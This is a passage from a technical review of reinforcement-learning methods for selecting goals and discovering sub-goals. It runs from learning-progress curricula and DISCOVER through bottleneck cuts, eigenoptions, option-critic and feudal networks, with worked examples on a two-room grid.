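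$$LP = C(\text{latest } l \text{ tests}) - C(\text{previous } l \text{ tests})$$

The program then picked type i, out of N types, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

Here is an invented example with ε = 0.4.

| Type of goal | Earlier success | Latest success | Progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
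| Push | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.55 |
| Pick and place | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The formula uses the size of the change and ignores its sign, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. In one run, success at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes, and the agent began practising it more. To test this systematically, Colas and colleagues shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. Agents that used learning progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance within 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that picked goal types at random.

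The rule also helps the agent avoid practising impossible goals. The researchers added up to seven types of goal involving cubes that moved at random, out of the arm's reach. With all seven added, an agent that picks types evenly spends 7 of every 11 episodes on impossible goals. The advantage of choosing by learning progress grew with the number of these distractions.

In principle the rule also handles the slippery floor, because a goal that the agent reaches half the time, whatever it learns, shows no progress. But the agent has to estimate progress from a limited number of tests. If l = 10, two successive success rates for such a goal differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone, which is more than half the progress listed for pushing in the table. More tests reduce the noise but make the estimate slower to respond. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator already lagged,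 so the agent sometimes kept practising what it had mastered or was slow to notice that a new type of goal had become learnable.

An agent also cannot tell from a success rate stuck at zero whether a goal is impossible or just not yet learned. In the table, stacking has the same progress as an impossible goal would, and the agent has a chance to find out whether stacking is possible only through the random share of practice, ε.

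### Goals that lead towards a target

None of these rules takes account of what the agent will eventually have to do. That suits an agent that should learn to reach everything, but it is wasteful if engineers want it to reach one distant target g*. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, added relevance to the target as a criterion. Their method repeats the following loop:

1. Select: the program scores the goals that the agent has reached before and picks the best.
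2. Attempt: the agent heads for that goal, and if it gets there, acts at random until the episode ends.
3. Relabel: the program stores the attempt and draws a batch of past steps, replacing the goal in 70% of them with one the agent reached later in the same attempt.
4. Update: it trains the policy and the value networks on the batch.

The score of a goal g, for an agent that starts at s₀, is

$$\alpha\,[V(s_0,g)+\beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)]+(1-\alpha)\,[V(g,g^*)+\beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)]$$

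The method trains six value networks and uses the average of their estimates as V and the standard deviation as σ. The networks tend to agree about places the agent knows well and disagree about unfamiliar ones. V(s₀,g) is high for goals the agent can reach quickly, and V(g,g*) is high for goals near the target. The σ terms favour goals the agent is unsure about. α sets the balance between the two brackets, and β sets the weight given to uncertainty.

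Suppose the agent in the two rooms has visited the doorway a few times, starts at (−4,2) and has (2,3) as its target. The scores below use α = 0.5, β = 1, correct values and invented uncertainties.

| Goal g | V(s₀,g) | V(g,g*) | σ(s₀,g) | σ(g,g*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4,1), the next cell | −1 | −10 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| (−1,3), the corner | −4 | −9 | 1 | 1 | −5.5 |
| (0,0), the doorway | −6 | −5 | 2 | 2 | −3.5 |

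The doorway scores highest only because of the uncertainties. Without them, the doorway and the next cell would both score −5.5, because both lie on a shortest route of 11 steps, and the corner would score −6.5.

A smaller α breaks the tie. For a goal x steps along a shortest route of length D, the score without uncertainty is

$$-\alpha x-(1-\alpha)(D-x)=-(1-\alpha)D+(1-2\alpha)x$$

When α is below 0.5, every step towards the target raises the score. For example, at α = 0.1 the next cell scores −9.1 and the doorway scores −5.1.

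The example assumes correct value estimates, which an agent doesn't have while it is learning. If the networks didn't account for the wall and estimated that the corner was 3 steps from the target instead of 9, the corner would score −2.5, higher than the doorway. The agent would then practise reaching a dead end until the value estimate improved. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that the agent may never reach the target if its estimates are overconfident.

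### Setting the balance

The program adjusts α during training to keep the agent's success rate on its practice goals near a chosen level. If the agent reaches too few of them, α goes up, which favours goals closer to the start. If it reaches too many, α goes down.

The formula printed in the paper appears to have a sign error. It adds 0.01 × (p − p*) to α, where p is the recent success rate and p* the desired one, so α would fall instead of rise when the agent succeeded too rarely. Training begins with α = 0, and under the printed formula α would stay there for as long as the agent reached too few goals. In the experiments, however, α climbed to about 0.15 and declined later, once the agent could reach the target. With the sign corrected, a success rate of 30% and a desired rate of 50% would raise α by 0.002 per episode.

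Diaz-Bone and colleagues aimed for a success rate of 50%, which worked best in their tests on ant mazes. Every target rate they tried did better than a fixed α. With α fixed at 0.5, the goals were too easy and the agent explored too little, while with α fixed at 0 the goals were too hard.

No weight on σ(g,g*), the uncertainty about the second half of the route, improved the results significantly, so the main experiments used σ(s₀,g) instead. With this change, the doorway in the worked example still scores −3.5, and the other two cells tie at −5.5.

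### A bound on the number of episodes

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting and with high probability, the target becomes achievable after a number of episodes N of at most

$$N \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{D\,d^2}{\alpha(1-2\alpha)^2(1-\alpha)^3\kappa^3}\right)$$

The symbol Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. D is the shortest distance from start to target, d is the number of features that describe a goal, and κ sets how far the agent can reach beyond the goals it has already selected. Doubling D doubles the bound, and doubling κ divides it by eight. The bound is lowest when α is about 0.1, close to the values that the automatic adjustment settled on.

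The size of the space doesn't appear. An agent that explores in every direction has to cover a region whose volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while one that explores towards a goal can stay near the route.

The proof works in stages. Selecting goals resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries many slot machines to find the best one. Known results for bandits guarantee that after enough episodes, the agent will have reached a goal whose score is nearly the best available. A point slightly further along the best route from there has a higher score, and the agent can now reach it. The best available score therefore rises by at least a fixed amount in each stage. The total rise needed is (1 − 2α)D, which is 8.8 for the two rooms when α = 0.1.

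The assumptions are strong:

- The true values are linear functions of d known features.
- After each successful attempt, the agent receives a noisy but unbiased measurement of the goal's true score.
- The space of goals includes the best route from any goal to the target.
- The agent can achieve any goal within a distance of (1 − α)κ of one it has selected before, where "achieve" means reaching it with probability at least α.

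The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption. The score includes the distance from g to the target, which an agent that has never been near the target can't measure. The researchers interpret the assumption as requiring that what the agent learns about getting from the start to g generalises, at least partly, to getting from g to the target. Neural networks that build their estimates from their own earlier ones don't in general satisfy the first two assumptions. And with α = 0.1, "achievable" may mean only one success in ten attempts. The theorem explains why a sense of direction would help, but it doesn't guarantee that a real network will acquire one.

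### How well direction works

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested their goal-selection method, DISCOVER, on an ant in a maze, an arm moving a cube, and a point in randomly generated mazes. Each task had an easier and a harder version, with 10 runs per method. DISCOVER learned faster than four alternatives: always aiming at the target, picking evenly among the places the agent had reached, MEGA, and DISCOVER's own score without the relevance term. The gap was widest on the harder versions. Several methods that explore without selecting goals, including one driven by curiosity, failed even on the easier versions.

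The clearest evidence for directing practice towards the target comes from the point mazes. The researchers counted the steps each method needed to reach the target in 10% of attempts, with a limit of 50 million steps. DISCOVER succeeded in mazes of up to six dimensions, while the undirected methods succeeded in two dimensions but always failed in more than three. In the arm task, where the space of goals is unbounded, aiming at the target every time did better than some of the undirected methods, which explored irrelevant regions much as the block-stacking arm had done.

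The direction can be rough. In a variant that measured straight-line distance to the target, the researchers added random errors to the target's position, and the agent still solved point mazes that the undirected methods could not. For the ant, they replaced V(g,g*) with values learned by a point agent in a maze of the same layout, which made exploration somewhat faster because the ant avoided dead ends from the start.

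A later comparison in *SUN* (2026) is less favourable to DISCOVER. It found that DISCOVER selected far more goals near the start than the other methods did. The agent reached these goals easily, then spent most of its time acting at random, as it does after reaching any goal. DISCOVER also did poorly in a set of rooms where the agent can get trapped, because it keeps one goal for the whole episode, even after the agent has fallen into a room from which it can't reach that goal. *SUN*'s own method failed in the same way when restricted to one goal per episode, so the problem is choosing a goal only once per episode, not the relevance score.

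There is also evidence that an agent can sometimes learn without selected goals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), a robot arm's goal in every attempt was the same observation of a block in the left-hand bin. It had no rewards or easier goals. Trained with contrastive learning, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block and pick it up, before it had ever put the block in the bin. The researchers say they lack a clear theoretical understanding of why this works. Always aiming at the target did much worse in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' tests, but they used a different learning algorithm, so the benefit of selecting goals may depend on how the agent learns.

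*Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses the starting point of each attempt as well as the goal, again to help the agent reach a single target. In the two rooms, such a method could start the agent just beyond the doorway so that it practises the last few steps first.

### Steady averages, unsteady goals

Most of these experiments use environments built for goal-reaching. Åström and colleagues used three ordinary environments that come with their own rewards. They trained agents that ignored those rewards and practised reaching observations, with goals selected at random, by novelty or by intermediate difficulty. They compared these agents with one trained on the rewards as usual.

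On the grid with a cliff, agents trained with any of the three rules found the best route slightly sooner than the reward-trained agent. On the frozen lake, random and novel goals led to a similar level of reward but took two to three times as long. The hardest environment had a car in a valley between two hills, one steeper than the other. The reward-trained agent reached the top of the steep hill in two of eight runs and learned to do so fairly consistently in one of them. The goal-trained agents got there sooner but kept losing the ability.

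The average success rate over a sample of the car's goals rose slowly and was similar under most selection rules, even though success on individual goals kept rising and falling. If an agent forgets how to reach (−5,−3) each time it learns to reach (2,3), and vice versa, its average over the two goals stays at 50%, but it can't reliably reach either. Anyone who plans to give the agent one particular goal needs to know its success rate on that goal and how much that rate varies during training.

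### Who does the choosing

Colas and colleagues wrote the list of goal types, the test of success for each, and the formula for p_i. Within a type, their program drew the specific goal at random. The agent therefore had less freedom than they suggest when they contrast it with agents that do as engineers ask, and sum up their own instruction as "do whatever you want, but be curious".

The agent supplies the numbers that go into the formula. In CURIOUS these are its recent test results, and in DISCOVER they are its value estimates and the disagreement among its networks. Two agents with the same formula but different experience will practise different goals, and no engineer has to decide in advance that the doorway should come before (2,3). But neither agent can choose to give novelty less weight than relevance, or drop the target. Even when DISCOVER adjusts α, it uses a fixed rule that aims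 for a success rate the researchers picked.

This kind of choice also ends with training. When a tester gives the finished agent the goal (2,3), the selection rule no longer runs, and the goal-conditioned policy directs the agent straight to (2,3). The agent practised reaching the doorway during training, but no part of the program now selects it as a sub-goal.

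## Finding sub-goals in the structure of the environment

Klissarov and colleagues review a large family of methods for finding the candidate sub-goals that an agent chooses from while it acts. These methods use the way states connect, and make little or no use of reward. Most treat the environment as a graph in which each state is a node, and a link joins two states if the agent can get from one to the other in a single move.

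### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small set of states that the agent has to pass through to get from one large region to another. In the two rooms, it is the doorway, which lies between the two cells in 1,225 of the 2,485 possible pairs (49%). A bottleneck can also be a moment, such as when the player in a video game picks up the key to the next level.

One way to find bottlenecks is to count routes. The betweenness of a state v is

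$$b(v)=\sum_{s,t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where σ_st is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Counting each pair once, the doorway scores 1,225 and the far corner at (−5,−3) scores about 3. The doorway doesn't come first, however. Its neighbours (−1,0) and (1,0) score about 1,266 each, because they lie on nearly all the same routes and also on some routes within their own rooms. They would make almost equally good sub-goals, but the calculation requires a map of the whole floor.

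An earlier method needs only a record of past attempts. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that are common to successful attempts and absent from failed ones. As Klissarov and colleagues present it, the score of a state s is

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}} p_i(s)\;\times\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}}\bigl(1-p_j(s)\bigr)$$

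where p_i(s) is the share of attempt i that the agent spent at s. Suppose the record holds two 11-step walks from (−4,2) to (2,3), each covering 12 cells, and the failed walk into the corner at (−1,3), which covered 5. The doorway scores 1/12 × 1/12 × 1 ≈ 0.0069. The start scores 1/12 × 1/12 × 4/5 ≈ 0.0056, and each further failure lowers its score. A cell that only one of the successful walks visited scores 0.

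The doorway's neighbours and the goal itself get the same score as the doorway, so the method needs another rule to separate them. It also can't begin until the agent has succeeded, which limits its value for exploration. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later version that drops the labels and looks for states the agent visits repeatedly while pursuing many different goals.

### Cutting the graph

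In 2002, Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, turned the search into a problem about networks. Their program stores every transition the agent has observed, picks a source state and a target state, and finds the cheapest set of links whose removal separates the two. The cost of a link from i to j is the share of the agent's departures from i that led to j. The program then keeps the cut only if its quality is high enough:

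$$Q=\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s,N_t)}$$

Here |N_s| and |N_t| are the numbers of states on each side of the cut, and A is the number of links between the two sides. A good cut therefore breaks few links and leaves many states on each side.

Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, preferred a measure based on how often the agent crosses:

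$$NCut=\frac{cut(A,B)}{vol(A)}+\frac{cut(B,A)}{vol(B)}$$

The first term is the number of observed moves from region A to region B, divided by all observed moves that began in A. It estimates the chance that an agent in A crosses to B on its next move, and the second term does the same for B. A low value is better. The table gives both measures for three cuts of the two rooms, assuming that the agent moves at random and spends equal time in every cell.

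| Position of the cut | Cells on each side | Links cut | Q | NCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between (−1,0) and the doorway | 35 and 36 | 1 | 1,260 | 0.014 |
| Down the left room, between x = −3 and x = −2 | 21 and 50 | 7 | 150 | 0.118 |
| Around the corner (−5,−3) | 1 and 70 | 2 | 35 | 0.507 |

Menache and colleagues tested their method on a two-room maze in which one move in ten failed. Performance improved noticeably within two or three episodes, compared with about 25 for McGovern and Barto's method. In a maze with two passages, the cut identified both, even if the agent had mostly used one.

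Cutting the whole graph works less well in larger environments, because the algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of states and the chance of finding a good bottleneck falls. Menache and colleagues therefore split the graph at each bottleneck they found and searched the pieces separately.

Şimşek and colleagues point out a deeper problem with cutting a graph of the whole environment. In an open grid with a shortcut between two distant cells, the ends of the shortcut are well worth reaching, but any cut of the whole grid either misses the shortcut or also runs past many ordinary cells. Their method, L-Cut, builds a graph from only the agent's latest stretch of experience, at most 500 steps in their tests. If the agent used the shortcut during that stretch, the graph has two clusters joined by a single link. The computation needed for each search also doesn't grow with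 the size of the environment.

But short samples can be misleading. Even on an empty square floor, an agent may linger in one part and then in another, so that its path looks like two regions joined by a narrow link. L-Cut therefore accepts a state as a sub-goal only if it has appeared in enough samples and was next to a good cut in more than a quarter of them.

L-Cut found one sub-goal in each of 50 trials on a two-room grid. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16. Şimşek and colleagues also tested the method on a task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, where it found about 12 sub-goals per trial. Of these, 93% amounted to reaching the passenger or picking them up, and only 4% were the main narrow places on the map. The agent learned both tasks faster with these sub-goals than without any, while randomly chosen sub-goals did not help on the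 two-room grid.

### Functions that change slowly

Spectral methods use the same graph but look for functions on it. A function f assigns a number to every state. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked states, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each state's number of links. The matrix D − A is the simplest form of the graph Laplacian, and

$$f^{\top}(D-A)f=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}\bigl(f(i)-f(j)\bigr)^2$$

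For functions of a given overall size, this sum is small when f changes slowly from state to state. A constant function makes the sum 0 but doesn't distinguish any states. The next-slowest function is the second eigenvector of the matrix. In the two rooms, it is negative throughout the left room, 0 at the doorway and positive throughout the right room. It changes fastest at the doorway, because a change there affects only two links, while a change across the middle of a room affects seven. L-Cut uses an eigenvector of this kind to divide its samples in two.

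The same function can also yield different sub-goals. An eigenoption is an option whose internal reward for a move from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s), so its policy moves towards higher values of f and stops when no move leads to a higher one. In the two rooms, the first eigenoption leads to a far corner of the right room, (5,3) or (5,−3). With the sign of f reversed, another option leads to a far corner of the left room. A bottleneck method makes the doorway a sub-goal, but these options pass through it without stopping. The next functions vary from the bottom of a room to the top, a difference that a bottleneck method would ignore.

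Such options are useful for exploration, because an agent that moves at random takes a long time to get from one end of the floor to the other. Klissarov and colleagues report that eigenoptions can greatly reduce the number of decisions needed to travel between two random states. They are less useful for reaching a particular goal. An agent that started at (−4,2), followed the first option to (5,3) and then walked back to (2,3) would take 17 steps instead of 11.

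For large environments, researchers train neural networks to approximate the eigenvectors. The networks learn to give similar values to observations that occur close together in time, while keeping the approximated eigenvectors independent of each other. Klissarov and colleagues cite successful results in Atari games and 3D navigation. However, most training methods assume that the agent can sample all states evenly, which it can't do in a place it hasn't explored. Researchers currently work around this by expanding the covered region in stages.

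### Where actions make a difference

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, looked for states where the agent's choice matters most. At a crossroads, the direction a driver takes can determine where they end up, while on a one-way street it hardly matters whether they keep left or right. They define the causal capacity of a state as the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random:

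$$C(s)=-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\log p(s'\mid s)$$

This definition gives the wrong answer when applied to single moves on a grid. In the middle of a room, the agent is equally likely to move to any of four cells, so C = log 4 ≈ 1.39. At the doorway, two of the four moves run into the wall and leave the agent where it is, so C ≈ 1.04, the same as in a corner.

For continuous spaces, Yu and colleagues use a different estimate. They take the sampled states about one action's distance from s, group those that lie close together, and compute the entropy of the group sizes. On open floor, the surrounding states form one unbroken ring, so there is a single group and the entropy is 0. A corridor has two groups and an entropy of up to log 2, and a three-way junction has three groups and an entropy of up to log 3.

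The threshold for a sub-goal was a score of log 2.5 in two simulated mazes and log 2.8 in two models of real houses. To exceed either, a state needed at least three groups around it, so a plain doorway with one group on each side would fall short. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that room entrances scored highest in an indoor map, so the result must depend on how finely the program groups the states.

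The complete method works as follows:

1. The agent wanders at random, and the program computes the capacity of each state it visits.
2. States above the threshold become sub-goals.
3. A network learns to predict which sub-goal the agent will reach next from each state.
4. The agent trains with an extra reward, based on a potential, for progress towards the predicted sub-goal.

The tests used random starting points and destinations, with a reward only on arrival. Combined with a standard algorithm called TD3, the method had a success rate at least 25% higher on average than the alternatives. Finding the sub-goals took under 3% of the computing time, but the whole run took about 5.1 hours, compared with 2.3 for TD3 alone.

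The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of sub-goals, because the other algorithms did not get the extra reward. Removing that reward made the method worse in the large maze. Replacing the prediction network with a rule that always picked the nearest sub-goal in space hurt performance badly, so a good set of candidates was of little use without a good way to choose among them.

Even with better sampling, causal capacity would only give an upper bound on the agent's influence. Yu and colleagues prove that the influence of the most informative action lies between 0 and C(s). Suppose one cell moved the agent to a random floor cell whatever action it took. That cell's capacity would be log 71 ≈ 4.26, the highest of any cell, although the agent's choice there would make no difference.

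### Why a whole state makes a poor sub-goal

In empty rooms, a state is just the cell the agent occupies. Most environments contain much more, so it matters how much of the state a sub-goal specifies. Suppose the two rooms had ten lamps that flicker on and off at random. The doorway would then correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and if sub-goals were complete states, the agent would need 1,024 of them to cover it. If the agent took the first of these states it saw as its sub-goal, it would have to be in the doorway when all ten lamps matched, which would happen on about one visit in 1,024.

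Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that most existing methods have this fault. Their own method keeps only the features that made a state interesting:

1. The agent goes to a known sub-goal and explores from there, guided by novelty.
2. If the novelty of some state rises well above the running average, the program stores that state and one or more dull states from around the same time.
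3. Image-processing software divides the picture of the novel state into candidate features, such as the player, a key or a door.
4. The program works out which features account for the novelty.
5. It builds a test that checks only those features. The test serves as the internal reward and the stopping rule for a new option.

In the simpler environments, step 4 resets one feature at a time to its value in the dull state. If f is the novelty estimate, s_N the novel state and c_i the same state with feature i reset, the drop is

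$$\Delta_i=f(s_N)-f(c_i)$$

and the program keeps features with a drop above 0.1. Suppose the doorway has a novelty of 0.9 when the agent first reaches it. Resetting the agent's position lowers this to 0.3, and resetting a lamp lowers it to 0.88. The program would keep the position and ignore the lamp, so the sub-goal would cover all 1,024 states.

One of the test environments was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards in which the player explores rooms full of traps and enemies. Features in this game don't contribute to novelty independently, so the program used approximate Shapley values instead. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in novelty when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one by one. The resulting sub-goals included entering a particular room, whatever the score or number of lives, and being near the skulls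 with the sword in hand. The number of options grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200.

The researchers compared four agents, with five runs each, on this game and two grid-based tasks. One explored with random moves, one sought novelty without sub-goals, one used the new method, and one used the same method but required the whole image to match. The new method had the best final score on all three tasks. The whole-image version did better than novelty alone on one grid task and worse on the game and the other grid task.

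An agent that rarely reaches its sub-goals also explores less, so the whole-image agent might simply have discovered worse sub-goals. To check, Bagaria and colleagues gave both versions the same fixed set of novel states from *Montezuma's Revenge* and let each build its own tests for them. The whole-image agent still scored 0, while the other scored about 1,100.

This is strong evidence against sub-goals that require a near-exact copy of a state, but weaker evidence against whole-state sub-goals in general, because the whole-image test allowed almost no difference in any pixel, in a game with moving enemies. The experiments did not test several earlier methods that use looser measures of similarity. The paper's method also relies on software that favours distinct objects, and some of its sub-goals depended on things the player can't control, such as an enemy's position.

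### When structure is not enough

Even a genuine bottleneck is often irrelevant to the task. In 1,190 of the 2,485 pairs of cells, or 48%, both cells are in the same room and no shortest route uses the doorway. Going from (−4,2) to (−5,−3) takes 6 steps directly and 14 via the doorway. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a decomposition that doesn't fit the problem can slow learning or lead to worse policies. They add that, with a few exceptions, researchers don't understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

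A method may propose a bottleneck even in an environment that has no clear one. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't store a graph. It compares what the agent has learned about a cell with an average over the nearby cells. Near a doorway, the best moves from neighbouring cells differ, so the average is a poor guide. The method counts how often the better estimate switches from one to the other as the agent enters a cell, and proposes the cells with the most switches as sub-goals.

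This method found doorways in grids of two to four rooms even when half of all moves failed, a level of noise that can make a stored graph inaccurate. But in a single room with a hallway, it marked cells along the hallway and near the goal, partly because of where the agent happened to explore early. Mesbah and colleagues suggest that some of these cells could still be useful, such as for leaving the hallway. They say no quantitative criterion exists for comparing bottleneck methods, so they compared maps of the results by eye. They did not test whether the sub-goals helped an agent learn.

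Methods that learn from experience also depend on where the agent has already been. If the agent has seen the left room and stepped into the doorway but gone no further, the doorway looks like a dead end, and cutting it off has a quality of only 35 × 1 / 1 = 35. Each new cell the agent visits in the right room adds 35 to the quality. The cut therefore helps the agent return to the right room only after the agent has found it by other means.

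A larger difficulty is that the number of states can grow much faster than the environment. If three agents shared the two rooms, there would be 71³ = 357,911 combinations of positions, and the first agent would be in the doorway in 5,041 of them, so no single state would stand out as the bottleneck. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) rejects graph-based methods such as L-Cut for cooperative tasks because they work poorly when there are many states.

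Their test environment is a grid where four agents have to block coloured laser beams for each other to reach the exit. Crossing a laser is essential but earns no reward. McGovern and Barto's approach can't start here because it learns from successful attempts, and the standard algorithms never produce one.

In an easier version with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The agents then learned much faster, but they did progressively worse as the reward was delayed by one to four steps. Knowing when they had passed a bottleneck helped these agents, but the researchers had to supply that knowledge. The researchers also tried two methods that learn sub-goals with the help of reward. On the four-agent task, neither method did better than a standard algorithm without sub-goals, although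 both solved it once crossing a laser earned a reward.

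## Learning sub-goals from reward and from recorded behaviour

Methods that search a graph for bottlenecks find sub-goals whether or not the task needs them. An agent can instead learn its sub-goals along with the task, so that reward determines which ones it keeps. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) did this for options in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. An engineer sets only the number of options, which ranged from two to eight in their experiments, and doesn't have to specify sub-goals or internal rewards.

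### Option-critic

Training adjusts each option's policy, each option's termination condition, and the high-level policy that picks the next option when one stops. The critic uses the environment's reward to estimate values, and these estimates guide the changes.

An option's policy shifts towards moves with a higher estimated value for the whole task, including whatever the agent does after the option ends. For the termination condition, the program compares Q(s, ω), the value of continuing with option ω in state s, with V(s), the value of choosing an option afresh:

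$$A(s,\omega)=Q(s,\omega)-V(s)$$

Training makes the option more likely to stop in s if A is negative and less likely if A is positive.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms is at (−2,2) and its goal is (2,3). One option leads to the doorway and the other to the corner at (−1,3), and the high-level policy always picks the better one. The route through the doorway takes 4 + 5 = 9 steps, and the route through the corner takes 2 + 9 = 11. If the agent is following the corner option, A = −11 − (−9) = −2, so training makes that option more likely to stop at (−2,2), which lets the agent switch to the doorway option.

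Bacon and colleagues tested the method on the four-room grid that Sutton, Precup and Singh had used, but without ready-made options. The agent learned about as fast as agents that used only single moves, and it recovered faster than those agents when the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Its options were most likely to stop near doorways, although the researchers had not told it that doorways mattered. With eight options, the method outscored DQN, an algorithm without options, on three of four Atari games. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

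### Why the options collapse

In the two-room example, A is −2 for the corner option and 0 for the doorway option. It can't be positive for either, because V is the value of the better option. Training can therefore make options stop sooner, but not last longer. Estimation errors make this worse, because any option that looks slightly worse than another by chance becomes more likely to stop. If the high-level policy sometimes chooses at random, A is slightly positive for the best option, but this only weakly offsets the tendency to stop sooner.

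Bacon and colleagues observed this shrinkage and say it is expected, because single moves are enough to solve any Markov decision process. An option that stops after every step leaves all the decisions to the high-level policy, so the agent no longer has sub-goals in any useful sense.

The options can also collapse in the opposite way. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single option may learn to solve the whole task. All the options train on the same reward, which doesn't depend on their being different. If two options both learn the full route from (−4,2) to (2,3), the choice between them makes no difference.

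### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to A, so that an option continues unless another is better by more than that margin. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes more computation than following one, so they penalised the agent by η each time an option stops. The signal for termination then becomes A + η.

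Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is

$$(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$$

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues 90% of the time.

In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments, options soon ended after every step unless the cost was applied. With the cost, options in *Amidar*, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, ended mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. The effect on scores was erratic. In *Hero*, the agent scored 2,625 without the cost, 20,100 with the best of nine settings and 0 with the worst. In *Asterix*, raising the cost η from 0.025 to 0.03 cut the score from 8,700 to 2,450.

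In the two-room example, the agent abandons the corner option if η is 0.5, since −2 + 0.5 is still negative. If η is 3, the sum is positive, so training makes the agent more likely to continue to the corner. The right η depends on the size of the values, which differ from task to task.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaced the fixed cost with one based on the options' values. The cost of stopping an option is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. At (−2,2), stopping the doorway option would cost 2 and stopping the corner option would cost nothing, so training prolongs the first and shortens the second. A separate predictor learns these costs. The researchers trained it to match the value gap because they showed that training it to maximise the agent's total reward minus the costs would make it set every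 cost to zero.

They compared five versions of option-critic on the four-room grid, with ten runs each. Every version reached the goal in all test episodes.

| Cost of stopping an option | Average steps per option | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Lower for options that last longer | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Value gap | 3.0 | 19.1 |

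The longest options led to by far the longest routes, so how long an option lasts is not a good measure of its usefulness. Even the best version's options lasted only three steps on average, and Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show the options specialising in anything recognisable. After the goal moved in a pinball maze, the agent with the new cost succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for the fixed cost, although results varied widely between runs.

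*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a different remedy, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, that does not change the cost. Their method separates the stopping rule the agent follows from the one it learns about, so the agent can act with long options and use the experience to learn shorter ones.

### Managers and workers

Option-critic trains every part of the agent on the same reward, whereas feudal learning rewards the low-level policy for following commands. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) divides a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares. At each level, a "manager" commands the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region.

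Dayan and Hinton based the design on two principles, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for obeying, whether or not the order was a good one. If the manager in the two rooms orders "east" and the worker gets to the right room, the worker earns its reward even if the goal was in the left room. The worker can therefore learn to cross the doorway before the agent has reached a goal. Under information hiding, each level receives only the detail its own choices require. The top manager receives the agent's room but not its cell.

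In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal agent at first learned more slowly than a standard one because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. It then overtook the standard agent, and did so again after the researchers moved the goal. It had also learned to carry out orders that its current task never used, which is useful if the goal changes but wasteful otherwise. The fixed regions also led to some poor routes, such as going north from a square where going south would have been shorter.

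Dayan and Hinton designed the regions and the list of orders by hand. Vezhnevets and colleagues had neural networks learn both. Their manager converts what the agent sees into a list of numbers, s, which can be pictured as a point in a learned space. It then outputs a direction in that space, g, as the sub-goal. The worker's internal reward measures how well its recent movement matches the directions it received:

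$$r_t=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\bigl(s_t-s_{t-i},\;g_{t-i}\bigr)$$

Here c is 10 steps. The cosine is 1 for movement in exactly the right direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement the opposite way. Suppose the learned space matched the map of the two rooms, and the order was "due east". Moving from (−4,2) to (−1,2) would give a cosine of 1, moving from (−4,2) to (−1,0) would give 0.83, and moving straight down would give 0.

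The manager learns only from the environment's reward. Training turns its output towards the direction the agent actually moved over the next 10 steps if the agent did better than expected, and away from that direction if it did worse. The worker receives both its internal reward and the environment's, which is a softer version of reward hiding.

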